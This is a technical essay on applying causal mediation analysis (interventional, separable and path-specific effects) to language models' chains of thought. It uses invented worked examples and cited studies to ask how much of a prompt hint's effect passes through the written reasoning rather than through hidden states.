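Researchers who distrust cross-world counterfactuals have redefined direct and indirect effects in two ways. For interventional effects, they give each subject a mediator value drawn at random, rather than the value that subject would have had. For separable effects, they split the cause into a part that acts only through the mediator and a part that acts only outside it, without intervening on the mediator.

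### A random chain in place of this run's own

Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, defines interventional effects with a variable that has the same distribution as the mediator but is independent of everything else about the subject. For a language model, let $G(q^*)$ be a fresh random draw from the chains the model writes for $q^*$, while $C(q^*)$ is still the chain that this particular run would have produced. The interventional direct and indirect effects are

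$$
\begin{aligned}
&E[Y(q, G(q^*))] - E[Y(q^*, G(q^*))], \\
&E[Y(q^*, G(q))] - E[Y(q^*, G(q^*))].
\end{aligned}
$$

(Miles keeps the cause at its changed value when he measures the indirect effect, which gives the counterpart of the total NIE.)

Since $G(q^*)$ is independent of the answer's randomness by definition,

$$E[Y(q, G(q^*))] = \sum_c P(C(q^*) = c)\; E[Y(q, c)].$$

The right-hand side is the third line in the derivation of the mediation formula, but here we reach it without assuming cross-world independence. For one pair of questions, the natural quantity $E[Y(q, C(q^*))]$ has the same value if the chain and the answer use separate random numbers. The interventional effects in the running example are therefore also 0.235 and 0.21. At temperature zero, the fresh draw is always the same text.

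Didelez and colleagues described the natural direct effect this way in 2006, without counterfactuals. They added that it is empirically meaningful only if someone can say how to carry out the intervention in practice. One of their suggestions is a placebo-type study in which everyone swallows an identical tablet, so the psychological effect of being treated arises in the same way for everyone, even though nobody knows its distribution. A splice is similar because the experimenter can sample a chain without knowing its probability.

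Natural and interventional effects differ when the chain and the answer share randomness. In the faulty program that used one random number for both, drawing the plain question's chain afresh raises the probability of B under the hinted question from 0.25 to 0.320. The natural effect describes the program as it runs, with the shared random number, while the interventional effect describes a program in which the fresh draw has made the chain's randomness independent of the answer's.

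### Chains pooled over many questions

A larger gap can open when the experimenter draws chains from a pool that covers many questions. No actual chain would make sense after all of them, so suppose that the experimenter draws only the kind of chain, supportive or default, and then supplies a chain of that kind for the question at hand. Take an invented set of questions in two equal halves:

| Questions | Chain without the hint | Chain with the hint | Answer |
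|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | default | supportive | A after either chain |
| The model is unsure | default | default | B after a supportive chain, A after a default one |

The hint never changes an answer, so the natural effects are zero for every question. It changes the chain on the first half of the questions, but the model ignores the chain there. The model does follow its chain on the other half, where it is unsure, but the hint leaves those chains unchanged. Across the whole pool, however, the hint raises the share of supportive chains from zero to one half. When chains are drawn at random from the hinted pool, half of the unsure questions receive a supportive chain, and a quarter of all answers become B. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 0.25, although the total effect of the hint is zero.

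Miles uses a counterexample of this form, in which the interventional effect can come arbitrarily close to 1/4 in either direction. His sharp null criterion requires any measure of an indirect effect to be zero whenever no individual's outcome changes through the mediator. The natural indirect effect always meets this criterion, but the interventional one does so only under further assumptions. He quotes an earlier reply by VanderWeele and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen, who thought that a complete separation between the two groups would occur only in "extremely unusual settings". That seems right for questions too, since a hint probably changes some chains that the model goes on to follow. But Miles shows that even without complete separation, the interventional effect can have the opposite sign to the individual effects when those all share the same sign.

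He illustrates the consequence with HIV patients in Nigeria. The cause is which of two drug regimens a patient receives, the mediator is how well the patient keeps to it, and the outcome is whether treatment fails to suppress the virus. He writes that even if researchers knew the interventional indirect effect was exactly 0.0014, this would not be evidence that adherence mediates the regimen's effect in any patient. It would mean that, under a policy that put everyone on one regimen, treatment would fail 0.14 percentage points more often if adherence followed the pattern for that regimen than if it followed the pattern for the other.

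Nabi and Benkeser likewise object that an interventional effect need not represent a mechanism, and they doubt that doctors would ever assign a mediator at random. A short program can randomly assign a language model's chain of thought, so that doubt doesn't apply here. The objection about mechanisms does apply, but it is easy to address. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) notes that the effect in its counterexample would be zero if researchers observed the hidden common cause and conditioned on it. Here the common cause is the question, so splicing within each question before averaging gives zero in the example above.

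### The nicotine-free cigarette

James Robins and Thomas Richardson introduced separable effects in 2010, after analysing a thought experiment by Pearl. Robins and colleagues develop the idea with the example of a trial that randomly assigns smokers to quit or keep smoking, then records who develops high blood pressure and who later has a heart attack. In the example, nicotine-free cigarettes will go on sale in a year. They ask how many heart attacks would occur if all smokers switched to these cigarettes, compared with if they all quit.

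Suppose that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other toxins in a cigarette don't affect blood pressure. People who switch to nicotine-free cigarettes would then have the blood pressure they would have if they quit, but would still take in the other toxins. Pearl would write their outcome as $Y(a{=}1, M(a{=}0))$, where $a$ is smoking and $M$ is blood pressure. But switching cigarettes doesn't involve intervening on blood pressure directly. Robins and colleagues therefore split smoking into nicotine, $N$, and the other components, $O$, and write the same outcome as $Y(n{=}0, o{=}1)$. This isn't a cross-world quantity, because $N$ and $O$ each take a single value.

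The split has to meet three conditions:

1. In the existing data the components always go together, $N(a) = O(a) = a$. Smokers take in both and quitters neither.
2. The other toxins don't affect the mediator, $M(n, o) = M(n)$.
3. Nicotine affects the outcome only through the mediator, $Y(n, o, m) = Y(o, m)$.

If there is also no confounding between blood pressure and heart attacks, the mediation formula gives the heart attack risk for people who switch. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of smokers and 20% of quitters have high blood pressure, and that a smoker's risk of a heart attack is 10% with high blood pressure and 4% without it. The predicted risk after switching is $0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 4\% = 5.2\%$, compared with 6.4% for people who keep smoking ordinary cigarettes.

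Once the new cigarettes exist, researchers can check the 5.2% by giving them to a random sample of smokers. A full test would have four arms, one for each combination of $N$ and $O$. *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events* (Stensrud, Young and colleagues, 2019) traces this four-arm design to a talk Robins gave in London in 2016. Two further arms, one with ordinary cigarettes and one with none, would show whether the components together reproduce the original treatment.

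Some treatments are harder to separate into components. Stensrud and colleagues discuss an oestrogen that is thought to reduce deaths from prostate cancer by suppressing testosterone, and to increase deaths from heart disease by promoting clotting. Castration also stops testosterone production but without the added cardiovascular risk, so it resembles the testosterone-suppressing component alone. Statins are harder to separate because they seem to reduce both dementia and mortality by lowering cholesterol. Stensrud and colleagues imagine separating the two effects with a surgically implanted device that carries cholesterol past the small vessels of the brain. They warn that when a split is possible only in principle, researchers will find it hard to judge whether the conditions hold.

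### A question with two readers

For a language model that reasons in writing, the split is easy to make. The program uses the question twice, once in the pass that writes the chain and once in the pass that answers. Let $w$ be the question given to the writing pass and $a$ the question given to the answering pass. In an ordinary run they are the same, as nicotine and the other toxins are in an ordinary cigarette. An experimenter can make them different by calling the model twice, which gives four arms:

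| Writing pass reads | Answering pass reads | Probability of B in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| plain | plain | 0.085 |
| plain | hinted | 0.320 |
| hinted | plain | 0.295 |
| hinted | hinted | 0.740 |

The separable direct effect compares the first two rows, and the separable indirect effect compares the first and third. They equal the NDE and the NIE because

$$Y(w{=}q^*, a{=}q) = Y(a{=}q,\, C(w{=}q^*)) = Y(q, C(q^*)).$$

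The first step uses the second and third conditions, and the last step uses the first condition. As with natural effects, the total effect can be split in two ways, and Breum and colleagues write out both for separable effects in general.

Each arm is a physical experiment that anyone with the model can run. An arm could also be part of a product. For example, a developer would implement the arm in the second row by showing the professor's line only to the answering pass.

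Other researchers have run experiments with the same structure but a different cause. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) takes prompts that people wrote while using the image generator DALL-E 2 and runs them on its successor, DALL-E 3. The cause is the generator a person was assigned, which affects both the prompt they write and the image made from it. The paper points out that mediation analysts usually can't observe the mixed case, but here they can.

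*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) has an earlier and a later training checkpoint of one language model each answer from its own reasoning and from the other's. The later checkpoint's reasoning led to better answers, but the two checkpoints responded similarly to the same reasoning, and the study detected no interaction between which checkpoint wrote the reasoning and which one answered from it. Without an interaction, the order in which these two were changed would not matter. A hint might behave quite differently, since it changes the text the model answers from rather than the model itself.

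### Checking the conditions for a splice

| Condition | In symbols | Text splice | Hidden states carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving both passes the same question reproduces the ordinary run | $Y(w{=}q, a{=}q) = Y(q)$ | holds | holds |
| The answering pass's question doesn't affect the chain | $C(w, a) = C(w)$ | holds | holds |
| The writing pass's question affects the answer only through the words of the chain | $Y(w, a, c) = Y(a, c)$ | holds | fails |

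Careless programming can violate the first condition. A program that saves the chain as text may split it into different tokens when reading it back, or leave out a marker that normally ends the reasoning. A researcher can check for this by pasting a chain back after its own question and comparing the answers with those from ordinary runs. This comparison serves the same purpose as the two extra arms in the cigarette trial.

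The second condition holds because the chain is finished before the answering pass receives its question. The third holds because a splice passes on only the text. A chain that quotes the professor doesn't violate the third condition, because the quotation is part of the text.

Carrying hidden states over breaks the third condition. *CASE* notes that in ordinary generation, the answer step reuses the states the model formed at the chain's tokens with the instruction in view. If a program keeps those states and swaps only the question's tokens before the model answers, the question the model saw while writing the chain can still influence the answer through the saved states, even if the chain never mentions the hint.

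Suppose the states saved from a hinted writing pass raise the probability of B after a supportive chain from 0.40 to 0.60 when the answering pass reads the plain question. The third arm becomes $0.7 \times 0.60 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.435$, and the separable indirect effect rises from 0.21 to 0.35. The extra 0.14 is an effect of the hint that comes through the saved states rather than the text. Pasting a chain back after its own question wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same text produces the same states whether the program saves or recomputes them.

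*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses attention masks, which control which tokens later computation can read, to separate an answer based on the chain of thought from one based on the prompt. If a mask only stops the answer's tokens from reading the question, they can still read the states at the chain's tokens, which contain information from the question.

An experimenter who runs all four arms doesn't need the mediation formula, so the list omits confounding between the chain and the answer. Robins and colleagues point out that under conditions like these, the separable and natural effects are equal even when confounding invalidates the formula. For example, in the commercial service with secret instructions, the second arm gives the correct 0.35 if the two passes share a session's instruction, while the formula gives 0.32.

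### Whether natural effects are still needed

Robins and colleagues think researchers can do without nested counterfactuals such as $Y(q, C(q^*))$. They compare them to Wittgenstein's ladder, which one may "kick away" after climbing it. Separable effects require no intervention on the mediator, make claims that a future trial could refute, and are easier to discuss with doctors. Pearl's own examples also support using separable effects, since he argued for the importance of natural effects by describing modified treatments. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) similarly argues that nobody can carry out a cross-world intervention, while a component intervention only has to be meaningful.

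Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, reply that separable effects are answers to a different question and are "not universal substitutes for natural effects". Separable effects avoid cross-world quantities only if the cause really has parts that someone could change one at a time.

Chen and Lin (2025), in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect*, object that a four-arm trial can test whether nicotine has a direct effect on average, but not whether it has one in each person, since harm to some people might cancel out protection for others. If the conditions hold only on average, the separable indirect effect can be nonzero even when nobody's outcome changes through the mediator, the same fault Miles found in interventional effects. If they hold for every individual, the separable indirect effect equals the natural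 one, but the assumptions are stronger than Pearl's and no trial can verify them. Chen and Lin conclude that the natural indirect effect is the most fundamental of the three.

Both objections are weaker for language models than for patients. The question goes to two model calls, one that writes the chain of thought and one that writes the answer, and a developer may have good reasons to give them different inputs. The conditions also hold in every run because they follow from how the program passes text from one call to the next, so nobody has to infer them from averages.

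However, separable effects don't settle which two-reader experiment to run. Two programs can both give the two passes different questions and still produce different indirect effects. In the example, the effect is 0.21 if the program recomputes hidden states and 0.35 if it saves them. Both figures are correct for their own programs. To choose 0.21, the experimenter must first decide to measure how much of the hint's effect goes through the written words, which is how the natural indirect effect is defined. The two-reader construction is still the better guide to running the experiment, because the experimenter has to specify everything that passes from the first call to the second.

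## Hidden state shared by the reasoning and the answer

A language model computes a large set of internal vectors for the question before it writes the first word of its chain of thought. Those vectors may determine the answer. If they do, the model would write a chain that leads to that answer, and would give the same answer whatever the chain contained. The chain and the answer would agree because both came from the same internal state, much as the same people took ivermectin and used the clinic because they were inclined to accept care. That state might then be an unmeasured confounder that makes any split of a hint's effect into direct and indirect parts wrong.

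### Answers that are readable before the chain

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such a state in five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models answering yes-or-no questions. For 500 questions, they recorded an internal vector at the last token before the chain. They computed a direction by subtracting the average vector for questions the model went on to answer no from the average for those it answered yes. They then ranked 500 new questions by how closely their vectors aligned with this direction. They scored the ranking by its AUC, the chance that a random yes question ranks above a random no question, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

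| Task | AUC, lowest and highest of five models | Average accuracy gained by writing a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | 1.2 points |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993 to 0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Judging statements about sports | 0.808 to 0.961 | 9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | 9.7 points |

The early hidden state predicts the answer almost perfectly on the two tasks where a chain of thought barely helps. It predicts the answer much less accurately on logical deduction, probably because the models work out those answers while writing the chain.

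Cox and colleagues also added the direction to the model's vectors as it wrote, which often reversed the answer, and more reliably than adding a random direction of the same size. Some of the altered chains invented a premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, while others drew a conclusion that didn't follow from their true premises. But the researchers changed the vectors at every token after the prompt, including those of the answer, so part of the effect on the answer may be direct. In the one reasoning model they tried, they had some success reading the answer early but little changing it.

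Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, report something similar for reasoning models that decide whether to call an external tool. A probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors) could sometimes predict the decision before the model generated its first reasoning token. Shifting the vectors along the probe's direction changed 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark.

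A model can form an answer early and still change it. Cox and colleagues replaced correct chains of thought about anachronisms with misleading ones, and more than half the answers changed in every model, even though the early state had been most predictive on this task. We therefore can't infer much about the size of the direct and indirect effects from an early answer.

### Why the state is not a confounder for a fixed question

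A confounder has to vary between runs, and for a given question this state doesn't. Let $r(q)$ be the vectors at the question's tokens and $s(q, c)$ the vectors at the chain's tokens when the text $c$ follows $q$. With fixed weights $\theta$,

$$C(q^*) = g_\theta(q^*, r(q^*), U_C), \qquad Y(q, c) = h_\theta(q, r(q), c, s(q, c), U_Y).$$

The model reads the question before the sampler draws anything, so $r(q^*)$ and $r(q)$ are constants. For any given text $c$, $s(q, c)$ is also a constant. The only random quantities are the sampler's separate draws, $U_C$ and $U_Y$, so cross-world independence holds as before.

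Suppose a model answers the same question 100 times at a temperature of 0.7 and outputs yes 70 times and no 30 times. The state before the chain is identical in all 100 runs, so it can't explain why the answers vary. The runs differ only in their sampled tokens. The high AUCs come from comparing different questions, whose states differ.

*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) similarly assumes that the behaviour of generative systems that keep no memory between requests is determined by the input and internal randomness "rather than by who is asking".

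The hint changes the model's state, which then affects both the chain and the answer, but this doesn't break cross-world independence. The model's states under the plain question and the hinted question are both fixed, and two constants can't be correlated. In medicine, by contrast, a variable like this is a serious problem even in Pearl's models. Suppose a drug causes nausea in some patients, and nausea affects both how much aspirin they take and how well they recover. A sensitive stomach may influence both a patient's aspirin use without the drug and the same patient's recovery on it, so cross-world independence fails.

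Pasting a chain of thought back after its own question tests this argument and can also expose programming mistakes. If the vectors depend only on the question and the text, the distribution of answers should match the original, apart from small numerical differences.

With sampled answers, the comparison takes many runs and should be made separately for each kind of chain. In the earlier program with a shared random number, pasting would lower the overall rate of B by only 1.5 points relative to plain runs, but it would lower the rate after supportive chains by 60 points.

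A model can pass the check even if it had an answer before it wrote the chain. That early answer is a function of the question, so the model computes it again when it rereads the question.

### A wider direct path

Hidden state does affect the split in another way, by giving the question more routes to the answer. *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) describes how, for each new token, a model's attention compares a query vector with the stored key vectors of all earlier tokens and reads their value vectors. The vectors stored for the chain's tokens can therefore carry information from the question to the answer. A hint can reach the answer this way without changing a word of the chain.

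A splice does not block this route, because the model recomputes the chain's vectors with the hinted question in its context. Whatever those vectors contribute to the answer counts towards the natural direct effect.

*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) studies the same kind of route within a prompt. The researchers changed one field in a prompt, then compared the effect of updating only the vectors at that field with the effect of also updating all the vectors after it. They found that the model had already computed what followed from the field and stored the result at a few later tokens, such as punctuation marks and line breaks. The model read the result from those tokens when it made its decision, instead of deriving it again.

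The stored information can be unrelated to the words at that position. Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, trained models to summarize each block of their reasoning and then continue without the block. In one test, they inserted a random five-digit passcode into a block. The summary's text contained no information about the passcode, but a probe on the vectors at the summary's tokens identified 60% to 70% of the digits, compared with 10% for guessing. The probe still identified 26.7% of the digits in an 8-billion-parameter model and 23.0% in a 32-billion-parameter one when applied to the next summary, whose tokens could no longer attend to the block. It did no better than chance on a summary from before the passcode.

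A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. An appendix to *CASE* gives stronger evidence of use. Its method stops the answer's tokens from attending directly to the question's tokens. One test, on true-or-false questions from StrategyQA, blocked the whole question in this way, kept the words of the chain fixed and swapped in a different question. A Llama model's answer changed 65% of the time.

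Random sampling could hardly explain this, since two draws from the same distribution over true and false disagree at most half the time. The new question must have affected the answer through tokens that the block didn't cover, most likely those of the chain. On ARC-Easy's multiple-choice questions, where the model could still see the options, changing the question altered only 0.2% of answers. Perhaps the chains there state the chosen option so clearly that little else can affect the answer.

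Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked for internal features that are active both when a model answers directly and when it answers after a chain of thought. Removing these shared features lowered the probability of the answer, and some of the important ones did not correspond to anything written in the chain. The study covers only questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without a chain, so it provides little evidence about cases where the reasoning changes the answer.

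### Three mediators for one hint

Researchers who ask how much of an effect passes "through the chain" may mean any of three things. Write $Y(a; w, c)$ for the answer when its tokens read question $a$ directly, the chain consists of the words $c$, and the model computed the vectors at those words with question $w$ in view. In an ordinary run on $q$, both $a$ and $w$ are $q$, and $c$ is $C(q)$. The three indirect effects are

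$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{words:} \quad & E[Y(q^*; q^*, C(q))] - E[Y(q^*; q^*, C(q^*))] \\
\text{words and vectors:} \quad & E[Y(q^*; q, C(q))] - E[Y(q^*; q^*, C(q^*))] \\
\text{vectors, question blocked:} \quad & E[Y(\varnothing; q, C(q))] - E[Y(\varnothing; q^*, C(q^*))].
\end{aligned}
$$

A text splice measures the natural indirect effect. A splice that carries over the saved vectors measures a second quantity. A third uses an attention mask, written $\varnothing$, that stops the answer's tokens from attending to the question.

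The invented model from the discussion of scales illustrates the difference. Its log-odds of B were −4.0 without the hint and +1.0 with it, and the words of the chain accounted for 2.5 points of the 5-point rise. Suppose that 1.5 of the other 2.5 points come from information about the hint stored at the chain's tokens, and 1.0 from the answer's tokens reading the hint directly. Suppose also that these contributions add up, and that blocking the question has no other effect.

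| Mediator | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect | Share mediated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 50% |
| Words and vectors at their positions | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 80% |
| Those vectors, with the question blocked | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 100% |

The 1.5 points of stored information count as direct in the first row and as indirect in the other two. The 1.0 point of direct reading disappears in the last row, so the hint raises the probability of B to 50% instead of 73.1%. The mediated share can therefore rise from 50% to 100% without any change in the text of the chains.

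The first row is the relevant one for someone who reads chains to find out why a model answered as it did, because a reader sees only the words. The second might suit a developer who can also monitor the vectors. The third describes a modified model, in which the share is 100% by construction. *CASE* states its faithfulness condition in terms of the visible text, but its proof about the mask applies only once the vectors at the chain's tokens are fixed. The paper acknowledges that those vectors may still contain information about the question.

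Deleting the question before the model answers makes the model recompute the chain's vectors without it, so only the 2.5 points from the words would remain in the example. *CASE* favors masking over deletion, partly because changing the question altered 20.2% of ARC-Easy answers under deletion and 0.2% under masking. But a deleted question can't influence the answer when the chain is fixed, so the 20.2% must come from something else, perhaps altered answer options or random sampling. This comparison is therefore a weak argument for masking.

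*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) treats the text and the internal state as competing mediators. One of its tests compares how well a model does with its state preserved and its text corrupted against how well it does with its text preserved and its state removed. If the removed state includes vectors at the text's own tokens, removing it also removes the means by which the text affects the answer. In that case, better performance with the state preserved wouldn't show that the text has no effect.

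### When an arithmetic answer becomes determined

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) studied problems that the models seem unable to solve while reading them. A typical problem gives A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3, and asks for A. In its chain of thought, the model restates the equations, calculates that B is 5, substitutes it and gets 6. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each token position and layer on 10,000 problems, and tested the probes on 2,000 others that shared no arithmetic expressions with the training problems.

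Across nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, the best probes before the chain predicted A correctly 18% to 26% of the time and B, which takes one addition, 29% to 67% of the time. During the chain, the best probes reached at least 93% for both variables in every model, usually a few tokens before the value appeared in the text. In a version with an irrelevant third variable, accuracy for that variable never exceeded 44%, which suggests that the models don't compute values they don't need.

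The researchers then took internal vectors from a run on one problem and inserted them into a run on another, keeping the words of the second chain fixed. Inserting vectors at the later parts of the chain often changed the final answer to the first problem's answer, but inserting them at the question's tokens had little effect. So for these problems, little of the question's influence seems to pass directly from its tokens to the answer.

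Kudo and colleagues conclude that the chains are faithful, but their experiment can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of other information at the same positions. The inserted vectors encode both the numbers in the first chain and anything else the model computed there. In one illustration, the written chain gives A = 2 + 4, but the inserted vectors come from a chain with A = 1 + 6, and the model answers 7, which matches the vectors rather than the visible text. The result therefore concerns the second mediator in the table above, not the first.

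Their findings agree with those of Cox and colleagues on logical deduction, where the early state was also least informative. Whether a model has an answer before it reasons seems to depend largely on whether it can do the task without writing out the steps. In this respect, temple-mound trivia is probably closer to spotting anachronisms than to arithmetic.

### The CoT Mediation Index

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues designed their index to detect chains that a model writes but doesn't use. They run the model on a prompt with reasoning and on one without, then copy hidden states from the second run into the first at the positions of the reasoning, one layer at a time. Let $\Delta_{\text{chain}}$ be the resulting fall in the log-probability of a reference answer. Let $\Delta_{\text{control}}$ be the average fall when they do the same at equally many random positions outside the reasoning.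 They count any rise as zero. Apart from safeguards against very small denominators, the index for that layer is

$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\; \Delta_{\text{chain}} - \Delta_{\text{control}})}{\Delta_{\text{chain}} + \Delta_{\text{control}}}.$$

The index is 0.5 whether the falls are 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.006 and 0.002, so a high value needn't mean that the reasoning has a large effect. If both falls are 0.6, the index is zero even though the reasoning has a large effect.

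Averaged over layers and 20 StrategyQA questions, the index was 0.123 for Phi-mini-MoE-instruct, 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for the larger phi-4, and zero for Qwen3-4B. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning increases a model's reliance on its chain of thought more than size does. They caution that a low value at one layer doesn't prove that the model ignored the reasoning, because an earlier layer may already have moved the information to other tokens.

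A bigger problem is that the models didn't write the reasoning. The StrategyQA prompts contained facts and sub-questions from the dataset, and the prompts for the GSM8K arithmetic problems contained that dataset's worked solutions. The prompts for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, had no reasoning beyond the line "Let's think step by step," so the models had nothing to bypass in what Sathyanarayanan and colleagues call a "near-total bypass regime." On GSM8K, the index ranged from 0 to 0.868 across 20 problems, all with DialoGPT-large, an old model built for casual conversation. Those scores indicate how much the model used a solution it was given.

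The index also compares reasoning with no reasoning rather than one question with another, so it can't split a hint's effect into direct and indirect parts. Chen, Plaat and van Stein make a similar comparison in the opposite direction in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* They copied internal features from runs whose prompts included worked examples into runs without them. This raised the log-probability of the right answer in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. The features came from the last token of the input, before the model had written anything, so this is an effect of the prompt rather than of a chain of thought.

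### Logs, summaries and vectors

Confounding arises when researchers analyse logs of ordinary runs on many questions. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and that the chain never affects the answer. On easy questions, 90% of chains and 90% of answers are correct, independently of each other. On hard questions, both figures are 30%, again independently. In the combined log, 75% of answers are correct after a correct chain and 37.5% after an incorrect one. This gap comes entirely from the mix of questions, though it looks like a large effect of the chain. Splicing within each question would find no effect.

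*The Partial Testimony of Logs* studies a related problem, in which an unrecorded trait of the user influences both which model they choose and how well the result serves them. It shows that randomized experiments and simulated outputs are enough to identify the effect of the model, and that the logs only make the estimate more precise.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs with Chain-of-Thought Are Non-Causal Reasoners*, were early to notice that logs can mislead about chains. GPT-4 gave the right answer after an incorrect chain on 74% of six-digit additions. They therefore intervened, changing the chain with the instruction fixed and then the instruction with the chain fixed. For GPT-3.5, accuracy changed by the following percentage points:

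| Intervention | Addition | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the correct chain | −1.4 | +25.8 |
| Corrupt the model's own chain | −1.8 | −72.4 |
| Add a misleading hint, keep the model's chain | −55.4 | +0.4 |

Bao and colleagues assigned each combination of model and task to one of four causal structures, depending on whether the chain, the instruction, both or neither had a significant effect on the answer. Of the 24 combinations, only the chain had an effect in four, only the instruction in five, both in ten and neither in five. GPT-3.5 on addition is in the instruction-only group, where the instruction is a common cause of the chain and the answer, and any correlation between the chain and the answer in a log is spurious.

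These categories depend on sample size as well as on the model. A misleading hint lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.5 points on the 204 questions of FOLIO, a logic dataset, and this counted as no effect. A smaller drop of 1.7 points on 600 ProofWriter questions counted as significant. An arrow may be missing from one of these graphs only because the test was too small to detect the effect.

Some commercial services show users a summary of the chain instead of the chain itself, which creates a different problem. Even when the question is fixed, the full chain varies from run to run and influences both the summary and the answer, so it is a hidden common cause of the two. The summary may predict the answer well, but editing it would not change the answer, because the model does not receive it as input.

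Kontonis and colleagues measured the influence of hidden state in models that read their own summaries of earlier reasoning. They kept the words of each summary but recomputed its vectors without the block of reasoning it came from. An 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. Pasting the summaries back after the question therefore fails to reproduce the original answers, because the original vectors also depended on text that the model had since dropped. Part of the fall may have occurred because the model had trained only with vectors computed while the block was visible.

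Some models reason without any text. Coconut feeds the model's last hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. CODI trains a model to match the hidden states of another that reasons in words. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, describe both as causal systems in which each step depends on the question and all earlier steps:

$$H_t = f_t(H_{<t}, x, \epsilon_t; \theta), \qquad Y = g(H_{1:T}, x, \epsilon_y; \theta).$$

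Here $x$ is the question, $H_t$ is the vector at step $t$, and the $\epsilon$ terms stand for any randomness. An experimenter could in principle copy the whole sequence of vectors from one question to another without confounding, as long as the steps and the answer don't share randomness. But the vectors might contain a complete copy of the question, so we would learn little about reasoning from an indirect effect of 100%. Confounding appears when a researcher translates the vectors into something readable, such as the model's current best guess, and treats that as the mediator. Across questions, the untranslated part of the vectors can influence both the guess and the answer.

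Li and colleagues intervened on the vectors directly, setting one of six latent steps to zero at a time. This changed 10% to 20% of answers or more in several models on arithmetic problems from GSM8K, but mostly fewer than 10% on a test of common sense. The effect varied between steps and often peaked in the middle. The model would not normally produce a vector of zeros, so some answers may have changed because the intervention disrupted the model rather than because it removed a useful step.

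They also stopped the reasoning early and had the model answer from the latest vector. The share of common-sense questions solved levelled off within the first few steps, while the share of arithmetic questions solved often kept growing up to the sixth. When the same models reasoned in words, changing one step mostly affected the next, but in the latent versions, especially Coconut, changing an early step often affected the last step directly.

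## Effects passing through single steps of the reasoning

The natural indirect effect treats the whole chain as one variable, so it cannot show, for example, which sentence of a hinted chain changed the answer from A to B. Showing this requires splitting the chain into steps, which gives the question several routes to the answer. Token probabilities determine the hint's effect along some of these routes but not others, even when every step uses its own random numbers.

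Suppose that the chain for the temple-mound question has two steps. The model recalls a fact and then draws a conclusion. The question affects both steps and the answer, the fact affects the conclusion and the answer, and the conclusion affects the answer. The hint can therefore reach the answer by four paths:

- question → answer
- question → fact → answer
- question → conclusion → answer
- question → fact → conclusion → answer

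A path-specific effect is the change in the answer when only the chosen paths respond to the change of question and everything else stays as it would be under $q^*$.

### One fact with two values

Let $C_1(q)$ be the fact the model recalls for $q$, $C_2(q, c_1)$ the conclusion it draws for $q$ after the fact $c_1$, and $Y(q, c_1, c_2)$ its answer. To find how much of the hint's effect passes through the conclusion, we would keep the plain question and its fact in place for the answer but take the conclusion from the hinted run:

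$$Y(q^*,\; C_1(q^*),\; C_2(q, C_1(q))).$$

The fact appears twice here, because the answer depends on the fact the model recalls without the hint and the conclusion depends on the fact it recalls with the hint. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable in this position a recanting witness, because it can take different values on the two paths, like a witness who changes their story.

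How a step's values under two questions vary together depends on the sampler, because the step may use the same random number under both. Cross-world independence doesn't determine this relationship, since it concerns the chain under one question and the answer under another, which use separate random numbers.

For example, suppose the model recalls a fact that favours B 40% of the time without the hint and 60% of the time with it. It concludes B only if the hint is present and the fact favours B, and it answers B only if both the fact and the conclusion favour B. The model then always answers A to the plain question, and it answers B to the hinted question 60% of the time.

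Two programs can each choose the fact with a single random number $U$ between 0 and 1, using the same seed for both questions. One program lists the possible facts in a fixed order, so the fact favours B when $U$ is below 0.4 without the hint and below 0.6 with it. The other lists the most probable fact first, so the fact favours B when $U$ is at least 0.6 without the hint and below 0.6 with it. In both programs, the fact favours B with probability 0.4 without the hint and 0.6 with it. But the fact favours B under both questions in 40% of runs of the fixed-order program and in no runs of the sorting program, so the effect through the conclusion is 40 percentage points in the first and zero in the second. A program that draws a new number for each question gives an effect of 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 points.

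*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) splits a total effect by switching off one path at a time. Doing this in the order of the rows gives the following effects, in percentage points:

| Path | Fixed order | Most probable first | New number for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| question → answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| question → fact → answer | 20 | 60 | 36 |
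| question → fact → conclusion → answer | 0 | −40 | −16 |
| question → conclusion → answer | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total effect | 60 | 60 | 60 |

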